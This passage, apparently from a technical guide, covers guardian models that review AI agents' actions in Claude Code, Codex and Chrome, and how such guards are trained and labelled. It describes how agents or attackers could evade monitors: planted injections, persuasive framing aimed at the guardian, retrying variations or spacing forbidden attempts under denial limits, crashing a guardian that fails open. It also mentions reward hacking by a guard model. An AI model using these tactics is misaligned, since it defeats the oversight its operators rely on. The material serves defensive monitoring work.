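Without the history, the monitor missed more than a fifth of the split tasks. The monitor that judged the requests together had the history but still couldn't handle injections at all, and it flagged 63% of harmless transcripts even at its strictest usable setting. The harmless transcripts in the injection test contained the same planted instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent had ignored them. A monitor that reacts to the planted text therefore flags a transcript whether or not the agent obeyed it. *StepGuard* avoids this confusion by having the guard model answer separately whether a source of risk is present and whether the agent's conduct is unsafe.

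Most of the badly timed flags on split tasks came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early flag does little harm if the guardian only keeps a log, but a guardian that blocks actions would stop legitimate work. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's action also flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have taken its first harmful step.

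A single Gemma model wrote the agents' replies and simulated the tools, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real agents. But the reason for the failure on injections doesn't depend on this setup. A builder should show the guardian the earlier steps it needs and ask it about the next action.

### Claude Code auto mode

Deciding how much of the record to show is harder, and the three guardians now in wide use differ on this. In Claude Code, the guardian reviews only actions that fixed rules have not already decided. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, rules written by the user or the company come first, and they can allow a command, forbid it, or require a person's approval. The software then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder, which the user can inspect through version control. The guardian reviews nearly everything else, including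 shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), calls to outside services, and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

An allowlist that is too broad defeats this arrangement. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing anything that starts with "python". While auto mode is running, it keeps narrow rules but suspends broad ones, which would otherwise let the commands most capable of damage bypass the guardian.

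The guardian judges each action in up to two passes. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. It allows most actions at this point. If the answer is to block, the guardian reads the same input again and reasons before it decides. The second pass clears most of the false alarms, but it also allows a few dangerous actions that the first pass had caught.

Anthropic began with more than twenty block rules. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and skipping review on systems that other people share. The current list is much longer and includes very specific rules, such as one against deleting files in a shared temporary folder by pattern instead of by name. Exceptions allow harmless actions that match a rule, such as installing software packages that the project already lists.

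Anthropic's configuration guide describes the fixed order the guardian follows when rules conflict. Users cannot override hard denials, such as the built-in rule against sending data to outsiders. A soft denial does not apply if the action falls under a listed exception or the user specifically describes it. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but "clean up the repo" does not.

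Users can also tighten the rules in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the guardian blocks pushes that the policy would otherwise allow, until the user lifts the ban. It rereads the ban from the conversation at every check, so the ban can be lost if the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

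The software removes Claude's own messages and the results of its tool calls before the guardian reads the record. The guardian still sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and all tool calls except simple lookups. This information is often sufficient. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The guardian could catch the mismatch by comparing the request with the command.

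Tool results still reach the agent, so a separate probe scans them for planted instructions and attaches a warning when it finds something suspicious. When Claude delegates work to a second agent, Claude's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. The guardian therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts and its work after it finishes.

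### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex works without review as long as it stays inside its sandbox, and Auto-review examines its requests to go outside. The triggers OpenAI lists for a review include commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, and visits to a new website.

The reviewer is a separate Codex agent, a general model in a narrow role, limited by the software around it. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham* reproduces the description of an early version. That reviewer worked in a read-only sandbox, could not request approvals for itself, and did not inherit the user's rules about which commands may run. It approved an action only if the action's risk score was below 80.

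The reviewer sees more than Anthropic's guardian does. It gets a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can often use the outputs to tell where a file name or an address came from, but they may also include text written by an outsider.

The design depends on where the owner draws the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox in ways the reviewer never sees, or make a request that looks innocent. If the boundary is too tight, the reviewer has to judge a stream of trivial requests. In that case, OpenAI advises owners to loosen the boundary, for instance by adding one more permitted folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve everything.

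### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google gives its guardian the narrowest view of the three. Its browsing agent, which launched on 28 January 2026 according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), reads web pages and plans the next step. A separate model built with Gemini, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether the proposed action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page itself.

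This suits a browser because strangers write almost everything the agent reads there. Even a review on a shopping site can contain a planted instruction. If the user wants a T-shirt and the agent proposes to e-mail someone a password, the critic can veto the step without reading the page that caused it. The critic is less useful for catching errors that are visible only on the page, such as the wrong size in the basket.

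Other checks cover part of that gap. Parker describes a variant of the critic that decides whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent may open it. The system also asks the user to confirm when a site is on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks. The agent tries to pause before purchases and messages. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* adds that the agent may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account.

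### What a narrow view buys and costs

Removing the agent's words from the guardian's input keeps the agent from justifying its actions to the guardian. An agent trying to finish a task can produce a plausible sentence such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier", and a guardian that reads it may accept it as true. Removing tool results and page content keeps any hostile text in them from reaching the guardian directly.

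With this narrow view, the guardian often can't tell where a detail came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent asks to cancel "job abc123", which the user never named. The agent may have found the ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up, and the guardian sees the same command either way. The narrow view also hides useful answers. If Claude looks up whether a code repository is public, the guardian may see the lookup command but not the result.

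When Anthropic also showed the guardian Claude's messages and the tool results, the guardian did worse on a collection of 52 real overeager actions. The company thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. When the guardian saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Because the collection was so small, a few cases could account for a difference between setups.

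Caldwell and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They gave agents tasks in which the most direct route to the goal left the permitted scope. Five professional penetration testers labelled each of 4,897 tool calls, of which 7.7% were violations. Eight guard models then judged the calls under five views, three of which are shown in the table. Each cell gives recall, then precision, the share of blocked calls that were violations.

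| What the guardian reads besides the proposed call | GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General policy only | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 40% | 25% / 59% |
| Policy and user's request | 79% / 40% | 81% / 42% | 87% / 35% |
| The same, with earlier tool calls | 87% / 50% | 43% / 58% | 76% / 28% |
| The same, with summaries of tool results | 86% / 51% | 40% / 59% | 69% / 26% |
| Full record, including the agent's words | 86% / 53% | 44% / 58% | 63% / 26% |

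Including the user's request made by far the largest difference. A general policy doesn't specify which machines a particular client has put out of bounds, so seven of the eight models caught almost no violations without the request. The effect of adding text beyond the request varied by model. GLM-5.2 improved with the earlier tool calls. GPT-5.4-mini got worse by both measures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked more accurately but missed over half the violations.

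Auto mode's guardian also ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, with a view much like the one in the table's third row. Anthropic uses different instructions and a different kind of task, so the 43% is weak evidence about auto mode. It is still a reason to test a view with the model that will use it, and to test again when the model changes. Caldwell and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could manipulate the guard models through the text they read, so the wider views may be riskier than the table suggests.

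Some later changes to auto mode gave the guardian more information, and its performance improved. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks against auto mode, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the guardian more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This seems to conflict with the finding that more text hurts performance. A plausible explanation is that ordinary software can supply such facts, whereas the agent and outsiders write most of the text that Anthropic removes.

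The builder can therefore sort the record by who wrote each part. The guardian sees the user's request and any facts that the surrounding software has checked itself. It doesn't see text from the agent or from outsiders unless tests show that it needs to. The guardian can also require that the action itself contain the missing evidence. For example, auto mode blocks a sweeping delete command if its target is given as a variable that the guardian can't resolve, and Claude can then repeat the command with the exact path written out.

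A guardian can be deliberately misled no matter what it is allowed to see. OpenAI's testers found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into allowing commands that the user had not approved.

### From logging to suspension

A verdict has no effect until the software acts on it, and the mildest response is to log it. Logging doesn't stop the action, so a violation goes ahead whether or not the guardian flags it, and a wrong flag takes a reviewer a few minutes to check. Logging suits actions that people can easily undo and new guardians whose error rates are unknown. The owner can compare a new guardian's verdicts with human decisions before letting it block actions.

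A warning lets the work continue but alerts someone to be careful. When auto mode's guardian finds something suspicious in a second agent's finished work, Claude still receives that agent's report, with a security warning at the top. Discarding the report because of one wrong verdict could waste hours of good work. A wrong warning mostly leads to extra checking, but readers learn to ignore warnings if they are often wrong. Threats are more likely to get through with a warning than with a block, because even a correct warning may not change what the agent does. Warnings suit cases where the evidence is weak and the material has not yet caused harm.

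When they block an action, all three products tell the agent that it may look for another way. The guardian in *OSGuard* (2026), which checks agents that operate a computer through its screen, distinguishes unsafe actions from those unrelated to the task. It returns a short explanation with either verdict, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same point. Without the explanation, an agent might repeat the action or give up on a task it could have finished safely.

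Codex gives the agent a reason for the refusal and instructs it not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only by a materially safer route, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's snapshot of internal use, Codex found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three. In most sessions, Claude Code returns only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". A fuller explanation would help an honest agent more, but a dishonest agent would also learn from it what to disguise.

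Blocking an action and telling the agent why is a good default for actions that are hard to undo, because an agent with another route usually has to retry only once after a wrong block. It is a poor choice when delay does damage or when the agent has no alternative.

The builder also has to limit how many times an agent can try again after a denial. Caldwell and colleagues point out that if a guardian has no memory of earlier calls, a misaligned agent can easily submit variations until one passes. Auto mode pauses after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, and the user then approves actions by hand. Codex ends the current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews.

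In a long session, wrong blocks add up in a running total. At the false positive rate of 0.4% that Anthropic measured in March, an agent that does nothing wrong would collect 20 wrong blocks after about 5,000 actions on average. A count over the last 50 reviews avoids this because old blocks drop out of it, but an agent that spaces out its attempts at forbidden actions can stay under that count's limit indefinitely. A builder who expects long sessions could use the recent count to stop the agent and the running total to alert a person.

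Parker says the planning model in Chrome can return control to the user after repeated failures, which leaves part of the decision with the monitored system. It seems safer to have ordinary software count the denials, since an agent that has gone wrong may not stop itself.

Needless escalations interrupt people and delay tasks, and too many lead to the habitual approvals that guardians were meant to replace. Escalation makes sense when an action is serious and whether it is allowed depends on something only the user knows, such as whether "clean up" included the shared branches. The person needs enough information to decide. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), once the agent has used up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person the complete history, including all the feedback.

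Escalation also requires someone to be available to respond. Claude Code can run unattended, and the March 2026 version ended an unattended run when denials reached the limit. The current version refuses the action but lets the agent continue. This keeps a series of false alarms from ending an overnight job, but it also gives a persistent agent more attempts to get past the guardian. For unattended work with access to valuable systems, ending the run is safer.

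Suspension is the strongest response short of a report to the police or a regulator. The owner might freeze an agent's account, withdraw its passwords, or stop every copy of it across the company. A wrong suspension halts work unrelated to the suspicious action and can leave a job half done, such as moving a database to a new server. Suspension is appropriate when there is strong evidence that someone has taken over the agent or that the agent is causing continuing damage. A guardian could impose a short pause by itself when seconds matter, but a person should decide whether to continue the suspension.

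### When the guardian gives no answer

Guard models can crash, time out or return answers that the software can't read. A guardian fails closed if the software blocks the action in such cases. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* that Codex does this. Claude Code also denies an action when the guardian returns no usable verdict. If a guardian failed open, the software would allow the action, and an attacker could get past the guardian by crashing it or overloading its server.

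The system should distinguish a guardian's failure to reach a verdict from a verdict against the action. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe, so the agent has less reason to abandon a harmless plan. Claude Code likewise leaves some failed reviews out of its count of repeated blocks, though it can end the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

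If the guardian fails closed, an outage stops all the work that depends on it. Failing closed can also do harm when inaction is the greater danger. Suppose an agent discovers that a customer database is open to the public and tries to block public access. If the guardian times out, the database stays open. The builder can identify such protective actions in advance and use a fixed rule to allow them without a verdict. Auto mode makes another kind of exception for a second agent's finished report. If the guardian is unavailable, Claude still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

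### The human off switch

Etzioni and Etzioni wanted every system, including guardians, to have an off switch. This means a person must be able to stop the monitored system without the guardian's approval. Chrome shows the user a log of the agent's steps and lets the user pause the task, take it over or stop it at any time. The switch should use ordinary software to cut off the agent's access, because a request to stop works only if the agent complies.

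Switching off the guardian needs more care, because the agent might then run with nobody checking it. In Claude Code, authority returns to people instead of passing to the agent. When auto mode is unavailable, a session starts in manual mode, in which a person approves most actions. A company's administrators can also turn auto mode off, and sessions already running leave it once the setting reaches them.

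A guardian should treat a user's order to proceed with more caution than an order to stop. In Codex, a user can override a denial, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which sees the user's approval and can refuse again if the policy does not let users authorise that kind of action. To get past a hard denial in Claude Code, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Even outside auto mode, an administrator's fixed deny rules still apply to anything the agent tries.

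## Training the guardian

The guardians in Claude Code and Codex are general models that work from written instructions. A builder can instead train a smaller model that only judges compliance. The choice affects the guardian's speed, cost and accuracy.

### Instructing a general model or training a dedicated one

Instructing a general model takes the least preparation. The builder puts the policy in the prompt and can change the guardian's behaviour by editing a sentence. This approach uses more computing at run time, because a large model has to read the policy and reason about it at every check. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some of the company's recent launches.

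Training a dedicated guard moves much of the work to the start. The builder has to collect thousands of labelled cases, but the resulting model can be small and fast. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two guards to stop Anthropic's chatbot from helping with chemical weapons, one to check users' messages and one to check the chatbot's answers. They compared the pair with three versions of a larger Claude model that was given only instructions, not trained for the task. The trained guards stopped the most attacks, about 95%. They also added the least computing (23.7%) and the fewest extra refusals on ordinary traffic (0.38 percentage points).

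The advantage is smaller when the rules vary. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested guards on rules about tool calls, such as a $500 limit on a single transfer. Every forbidden call in their test used a tool that the policy allowed, so a guard had to check the amount, the record or the date. They trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, and compared it with general models that were given only instructions. The last two columns cover groups of simulated applications absent from the training data.

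| Who enforces the policy | Violating tasks let through | Permitted tasks stopped | Let through, new applications | Stopped, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself, told the policy | 14.8% | 8.8% | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| GPT-6-luna, instructed | 16.6% | 15.1% | 13.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | 10.5% | 5.2% | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructed | 19.6% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 2.0% |
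| Qwen3-14B, trained | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

On familiar applications, the trained guard and Haiku 4.5 made the same number of errors overall, but more of the trained guard's errors were wrongful blocks. On new applications, the trained guard made fewer errors of both kinds, wrongful blocks and wrongful approvals.

Training changed the Qwen model less than the last two rows suggest. The guard could answer "verify" instead of "block", but only "block" stopped a call. Shang and colleagues recalculated the results for familiar applications as if "verify" had also stopped the call. On that basis, the instructed model let through 3.2% of violating tasks and the trained model 3.0%, while they stopped 14.6% and 12.5% of permitted tasks, respectively. So the model already flagged most violations before training, and training mainly made it more likely to block them.

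Better instructions also helped and cost almost nothing. When the researchers asked the untrained model to cite the relevant clause and the evidence before giving its verdict, the share of violations it let through fell from 24.5% to 19.6%, and the share of permitted tasks it stopped fell from 10.7% to 3.6%. A different threshold and a better prompt are worth trying before paying for training.

Systems with heavy traffic often use two guards in sequence. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a classifier that needs very little computation screens every exchange by reading the chatbot's activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the same system, reports that it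 uses 40 times less computation than running a full classifier on every exchange. Any builder can copy the two stages, but reading activations requires access to the monitored model's internals, which a company that rents its agent from a developer usually lacks.

A general model instructed to apply the policy is the sensible starting point when the policy is new or changes often. If traffic grows enough to justify a dedicated guard, the general model's verdicts can serve as training data once people have corrected them.

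### From fixed lists to policies read at run time

Early guard models had their rules built in. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) sorts text into a fixed list of harms, such as violence and self-harm. OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier of this kind infers the policy from labelled examples, without being given the policy itself, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. An owner can exempt a category on Llama Guard's list without retraining, but *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that structural changes to the list require it.

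Standard lists of harms leave out much of what a company cares about, such as unauthorised refunds. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

Hoover and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 new rules by adding a category called "Policy Violations" that contained the policy text. They tested it on DynaBench, their set of 543 conversations under custom policies. Its F1 score was 13.1%, compared with the model's average of 72.1% on six ordinary safety tests. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if a guard finds most violations and raises few false alarms.

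DynaGuard reads the policy at run time. To train it, its developers wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Language models then wrote conversations that followed or broke each policy. A small model trained only on harmful content reached an F1 of 33% on DynaBench, while the same model trained on the varied policies reached 75%. On a test of ordinary harmful content, the first version scored 80% and the second 68%, so the developers trained the final version on both kinds of data.

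DynaGuard can answer immediately or reason first, but reasoning raised the largest version's F1 on DynaBench only from 72.5% to 73.1%. That version got 73% of cases wrong when the rule depended on factual knowledge, and 53% when it had to count something, such as how often a customer had asked for a representative. Ordinary software counts reliably, so a builder can leave counting rules to a formal monitor.

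OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes that anyone can download. A developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. It is based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model received several policies at once and had to judge each text correctly under all of them. The larger version did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI also acknowledges in the report that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better.

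Even the best of these models was wrong on at least one policy about half the time, so narrowing the task helps. *RePolicy* (2026) describes a guard that learns to pick the applicable policy from a library that also contains unrelated policies and decoys. The guard reads that policy in full only after picking it, and then judges the trajectory.

### Pairs of cases that differ in one respect

A guard that receives a policy may still ignore it. If most training cases in which an agent e-mails a customer's file are violations, the guard can score well by flagging every such e-mail. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses training data designed to make this shortcut fail.

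AdaGuard reads a list of labelled rules and the record of what an agent did. It writes a short analysis, then lists the rules the agent broke or gives a code meaning "none". The dataset has 10,939 training cases and 1,000 test cases, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Feng and colleagues made altered copies of records of agents at work.

In some copies, the record stays the same but part of the policy is different, such as a permission, a threshold or an exception. The lost-parcel e-mail under policies A and B would be one such pair. The agent's actions are the same in both cases, so only a guard that reads the policy can judge both correctly.

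Other copies keep the policy and change what happened, such as whether the agent had authorisation, whether it refused or went ahead, or whether the tool call succeeded. The guard can learn from these, for example, that a failed tool call breaks a ban on attempting an action but not a ban on completing it. Feng and colleagues call both kinds of copy counterfactuals. They also shuffled and relabelled the rules and added relevant ones that the agent had not broken, so that a guard could not learn that, say, rule 3 is usually the one broken.

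Other projects use similar pairs. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), on guards for images, builds 1,908 groups, each pairing one image with a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), on sorting legal communications, also checks for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on surface features alone, such as the length of a text or the presence of a phrase. If that classifier predicts the labels better than chance, a guard could do the same without understanding the text, so the data need rewriting.

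The reasoning behind counterfactual pairs is sound, but it is uncertain how much they help, because Feng and colleagues report no comparison with a guard trained on the same number of cases without such pairs.

### Supervised training and a graded reward

AdaGuard's training has two stages. Feng and colleagues started from Qwen3Guard-Gen, a fixed-list guard from Alibaba, in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model). In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce a reference analysis and verdict for each case. The verdict is a few words long, so each piece of it counted four times as much as each piece of the analysis.

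In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers of its own to each case and learns from their scores. Training makes the answers that score above the average for that case more likely and the others less likely. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that case.

An all-or-nothing score would treat a guard that finds one of two violations like a guard that finds neither. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for incomplete or excessive lists:

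reward = −0.5 + set overlap + 0.25 × sequence overlap

Set overlap is twice the number of correctly named rules, divided by the number of rules the guard named plus the number the agent broke. Sequence overlap uses the same calculation but counts only matches in the right order. Suppose the agent broke rules 2 and 5 and the guard names only rule 2. Both overlaps are 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.667, so the reward is −0.5 + 0.667 + 0.25 × 0.667 = 0.33. A full match earns a flat 1, and a correct list in the wrong order earns slightly less. The possible answers in this case compare as follows:

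| Guard's answer when the agent broke rules 2 and 5 | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rules 2 and 5 | 1 |
| Rules 5 and 2 | 0.88 |
| Rules 2, 5 and 7 | 0.5 |
| Rule 2 | 0.33 |
| No violation | −0.5 |
| Unreadable answer, or a rule that is not in the policy | −1 |

A very long answer that is not fully correct can lose up to another 0.05.

These numbers reflect a judgement about which errors matter. The penalty is larger for overlooking a broken rule than for adding one that wasn't broken. But a guard gets the same reward, −0.5, whether it overlooks every violation or accuses an agent that broke no rule. A company that would rather miss a minor breach than halt an honest agent, or the reverse, should change the reward accordingly.

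The reward also does not depend on whether the analysis is true. A guard can give the right verdict with a wrong explanation, so a reviewer should check the analysis against the record before relying on it. Rewarding good explanations is difficult. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that when the reward depended on expected keywords, a model could score highly by labelling a text harmful while arguing that it was harmless.

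Most of AdaGuard's improvement came from supervised training, which raised the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy on AdaGuard's own test from 58.9% to 88.4%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.5%, and raised accuracy on DynaBench from 74.8% to 76.8%. The 4-billion-parameter version got slightly worse on both tests after reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from a single run, and the software that prepared the inputs changed between the two stages, so differences as small as those after reinforcement learning may not reflect a real effect.

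Reinforcement learning may be more useful for correcting excessive caution. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* found that heavy supervised training made its guard flag more harmless texts, and used a second stage of reinforcement learning to counter this.

### Performance on unfamiliar rules

Feng and colleagues ran AdaGuard and its rivals on two tests, their own and DynaBench. About half the cases in each are violations, so guessing would score about 50%. Their paper reports accuracy, precision and recall, which are enough to calculate the share of permitted cases wrongly flagged. Unreadable answers count as errors. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for each rule.

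| Guard | AdaGuard's test: accuracy | Violations found | Wrongly flagged | DynaBench: accuracy | Violations found | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 58.9% | 26% | 8% | 51.9% | 2% | 0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 73% | 45% | 80.1% | 69% | 9% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3% | 83% | 4% | 71.8% | 73% | 29% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 82% | 3% | 76.8% | 75% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, instructed | 76.1% | 94% | 42% | 83.1% | 75% | 9% |
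| Jev | 82.4% | 88% | 23% | 83.6% | 72% | 5% |

Qwen3Guard was given the policy but applied its own list of harms, and it found 6 of 267 violations (2.25%) on DynaBench. It performs well on the task it was built for, with an average F1 of about 90% on English tests of harmful prompts, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). AdaGuard-8B started from the same model and found 75% of the DynaBench violations, so Qwen3Guard's low score was due to its training, not its size.

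The two guards that do read policies each did much better on the test that came with their own training data. DynaGuard-8B scored 80% on DynaBench but 64% on AdaGuard's test, while AdaGuard-4B scored 89% on its own test and 72% on DynaBench. Most of the loss came from false alarms. On AdaGuard's test, DynaGuard found about as many violations as on DynaBench but flagged 45% of permitted cases instead of 9%. AdaGuard-4B's false alarm rate rose from 4% on its own test to 29% on DynaBench. Under a new policy, a guard with this weakness would appear to be catching violations while blocking a lot of legitimate work.

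New rules are probably not the only cause. DynaGuard was trained on conversations, while most of AdaGuard's test consists of records of agents using tools, so the type of record was unfamiliar too. Each test also reflects how its makers judge borderline cases, which a guard trained on their data could have learned. Differences in these judgments may partly explain why GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 42% of permitted cases on AdaGuard's test but only 9% on DynaBench.

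A guard can score well on its own test and still do poorly on another. The smallest AdaGuard scored 82.6% on its own test but 51.4% on DynaBench, about as good as guessing.

Shang and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their trained guard still performed well on new applications, but those used the same ten families of rules as the training data. On VIOLA, an outside test of several agents working together, training cut the share of violating tasks the guard let through from 27% to 19%, but raised the share of permitted tasks it stopped from 61% to 67%. The figures for permitted tasks come from only 18 tasks of about 15 calls each, and one false alarm was enough for a task to count as stopped. In a separate trial with simulated tools, training cut the share of violations let through from 20% to 2% and raised the share of permitted cases blocked by about 13 percentage points.

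On each of the two tests in the table, GPT-5.2 beat the guard trained on other data, DynaGuard-8B by 12 points on one and AdaGuard-8B by 6 on the other. GPT-5.2 is an older model, and current ones would probably do better. A company whose policy will keep changing therefore has a reason to prefer a general model with instructions, even if a trained guard does better on today's policy. If the company does train a guard, it should leave some kinds of rule entirely out of the training data and test the guard on them.

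### Where the labels come from

All these training methods need cases labelled with the correct verdict. OpenAI relied on experts to label cases for the tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, but experts' time is expensive, and AdaGuard used almost 11,000 training cases. Many builders therefore have a stronger model do some of the labelling. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, takes human safe-or-unsafe verdicts from an existing dataset and has GPT-4.1 add the category of harm.

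Labelling models do better on simpler questions, so Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each conversation against one rule at a time. A conversation failed if it broke any rule. Training on these labels can teach DynaGuard a harder task, judging a conversation against the whole policy at once, which GPT-4o might not do well directly. People who checked 743 of the longer and more complicated cases agreed with the labels 92.6% of the time.

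Detailed definitions also help. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives the labelling model a separate document for each category. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. Each document includes a rule only if some borderline case would be undecided without it. The document is meant to determine the label, regardless of the labeller's own assumptions.

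A builder with no records can generate training cases from the rules. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. They had a language model without safety training write requests and answers for every category. They also translated and paraphrased these, disguised them with known tricks for getting around safeguards, and generated new attacks. More training data, more varied disguises and larger models generally improved the guards.

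The permitted half of the list deserves as much work as the restricted half. An early version of the guards, which covered a broader set of weapons topics, refused about 44% of the chatbot's traffic. For the later chemical-weapons guards, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and varied the training data more. These guards increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also generates harmless cases that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. For the online shop, a good pair of examples would be an e-mail that sends an approved delivery company exactly the three permitted kinds of data and one that also includes a phone number.

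Generated cases can have wrong labels, because a model asked to write a violation may write something harmless. *Narrow Decision Models* avoids this by reversing the usual order and setting the labels before generating the text. Code first draws up a specification of the case, with details such as the type of act and the deadline, and derives the labels from it by fixed rules. The engine then writes the text from the specification. The labels are correct as long as the text matches the specification.

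Shang and colleagues labeled each training case after an agent had acted. An attacking model wrote a request meant to produce either a violation or a permitted action, an agent that hadn't seen the policy proposed a tool call, and software ran the call in a simulated application. The label depended on the call the agent made, which could differ from the one the request was meant to produce. Over ten rounds, the researchers retrained the guard on new cases, including violations it had missed and permitted calls it had blocked.

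### How labelling errors reach the guardian

A guard learns the mistakes in its training labels. Random mistakes do limited harm, because the correct labels on similar cases outweigh them. Consistent mistakes do more harm, because the guard can't distinguish them from the policy. For example, if the labelling model always treats a note that a customer is in hospital until Friday as an ordinary delivery instruction, the guard will learn to let such notes through. If the same model also labels the test data, the test will count this error as correct.

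Labelling models err in consistent directions. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that some older models, such as Flan-T5, labelled too little text as abusive, while others, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too much. These tendencies persisted across datasets and prompts. The review links the overlabelling to safety training that encourages models to be cautious, so a builder who uses a chatbot as a labeller may get overly cautious labels.

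*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) analyzes mathematically how a teacher model's labels affect a student model trained on them. Under its assumptions, a student trained on only the teacher's most likely label predicts correctly under exactly the same condition as the teacher. A student trained on the teacher's two most likely labels can predict correctly under a weaker condition. Using two labels could help a guard that has to name which of 50 rules an agent broke. It doesn't help a guard that only chooses between allowing and blocking, because the two most likely labels are always "allow" and "block".

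The most direct evidence on compliance labels comes from *AgentPolicyForge*, because its rules are simple enough for ordinary software to check. The software found violations in 1,095 of the 3,311 published training records. Claude Sonnet 5, the labelling model, marked 180 of these (16%) as compliant. It flagged a call that the software had passed in only 11 of 1,941 records. People have not settled all these disagreements, so some of the mistakes may be the software's.

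The guard trained on Sonnet's labels missed fewer violations than the one trained on the software's labels, even though Sonnet's labels were lenient. It let through 8.2% of violating tasks, compared with 11.4%, and stopped slightly more permitted tasks. Each guard trained on its own set of generated cases, and the researchers ran each version once, so chance or the choice of cases may explain the difference. The result means that a builder can't predict a guard's errors just by counting the errors in its labels, but it doesn't show that lenient labels are harmless.

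Comparing two independent labellers is still useful because their disagreements show which records a person should check. In *AgentPolicyForge*, the software and Sonnet disagreed on 191 of the 3,036 records that the software could decide. An expert could review those in a few days, whereas checking every record would take weeks. This review would miss errors that both labellers share, so the expert should also read a random sample of the records they agree on.

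People sometimes disagree about a label because the rule is ambiguous. Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous rules and revised their labelling instructions over four rounds, until people agreed with at least 90% of the labels in a sample of 40. This gives cleaner data, but the guard will still encounter ambiguous cases in use. A guard trained only on clear cases labelled pass or fail can't learn from them when to escalate. A builder who wants it to escalate should keep some of the cases on which experts disagreed and label them "ask a person".

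## Testing the guardian and setting its threshold

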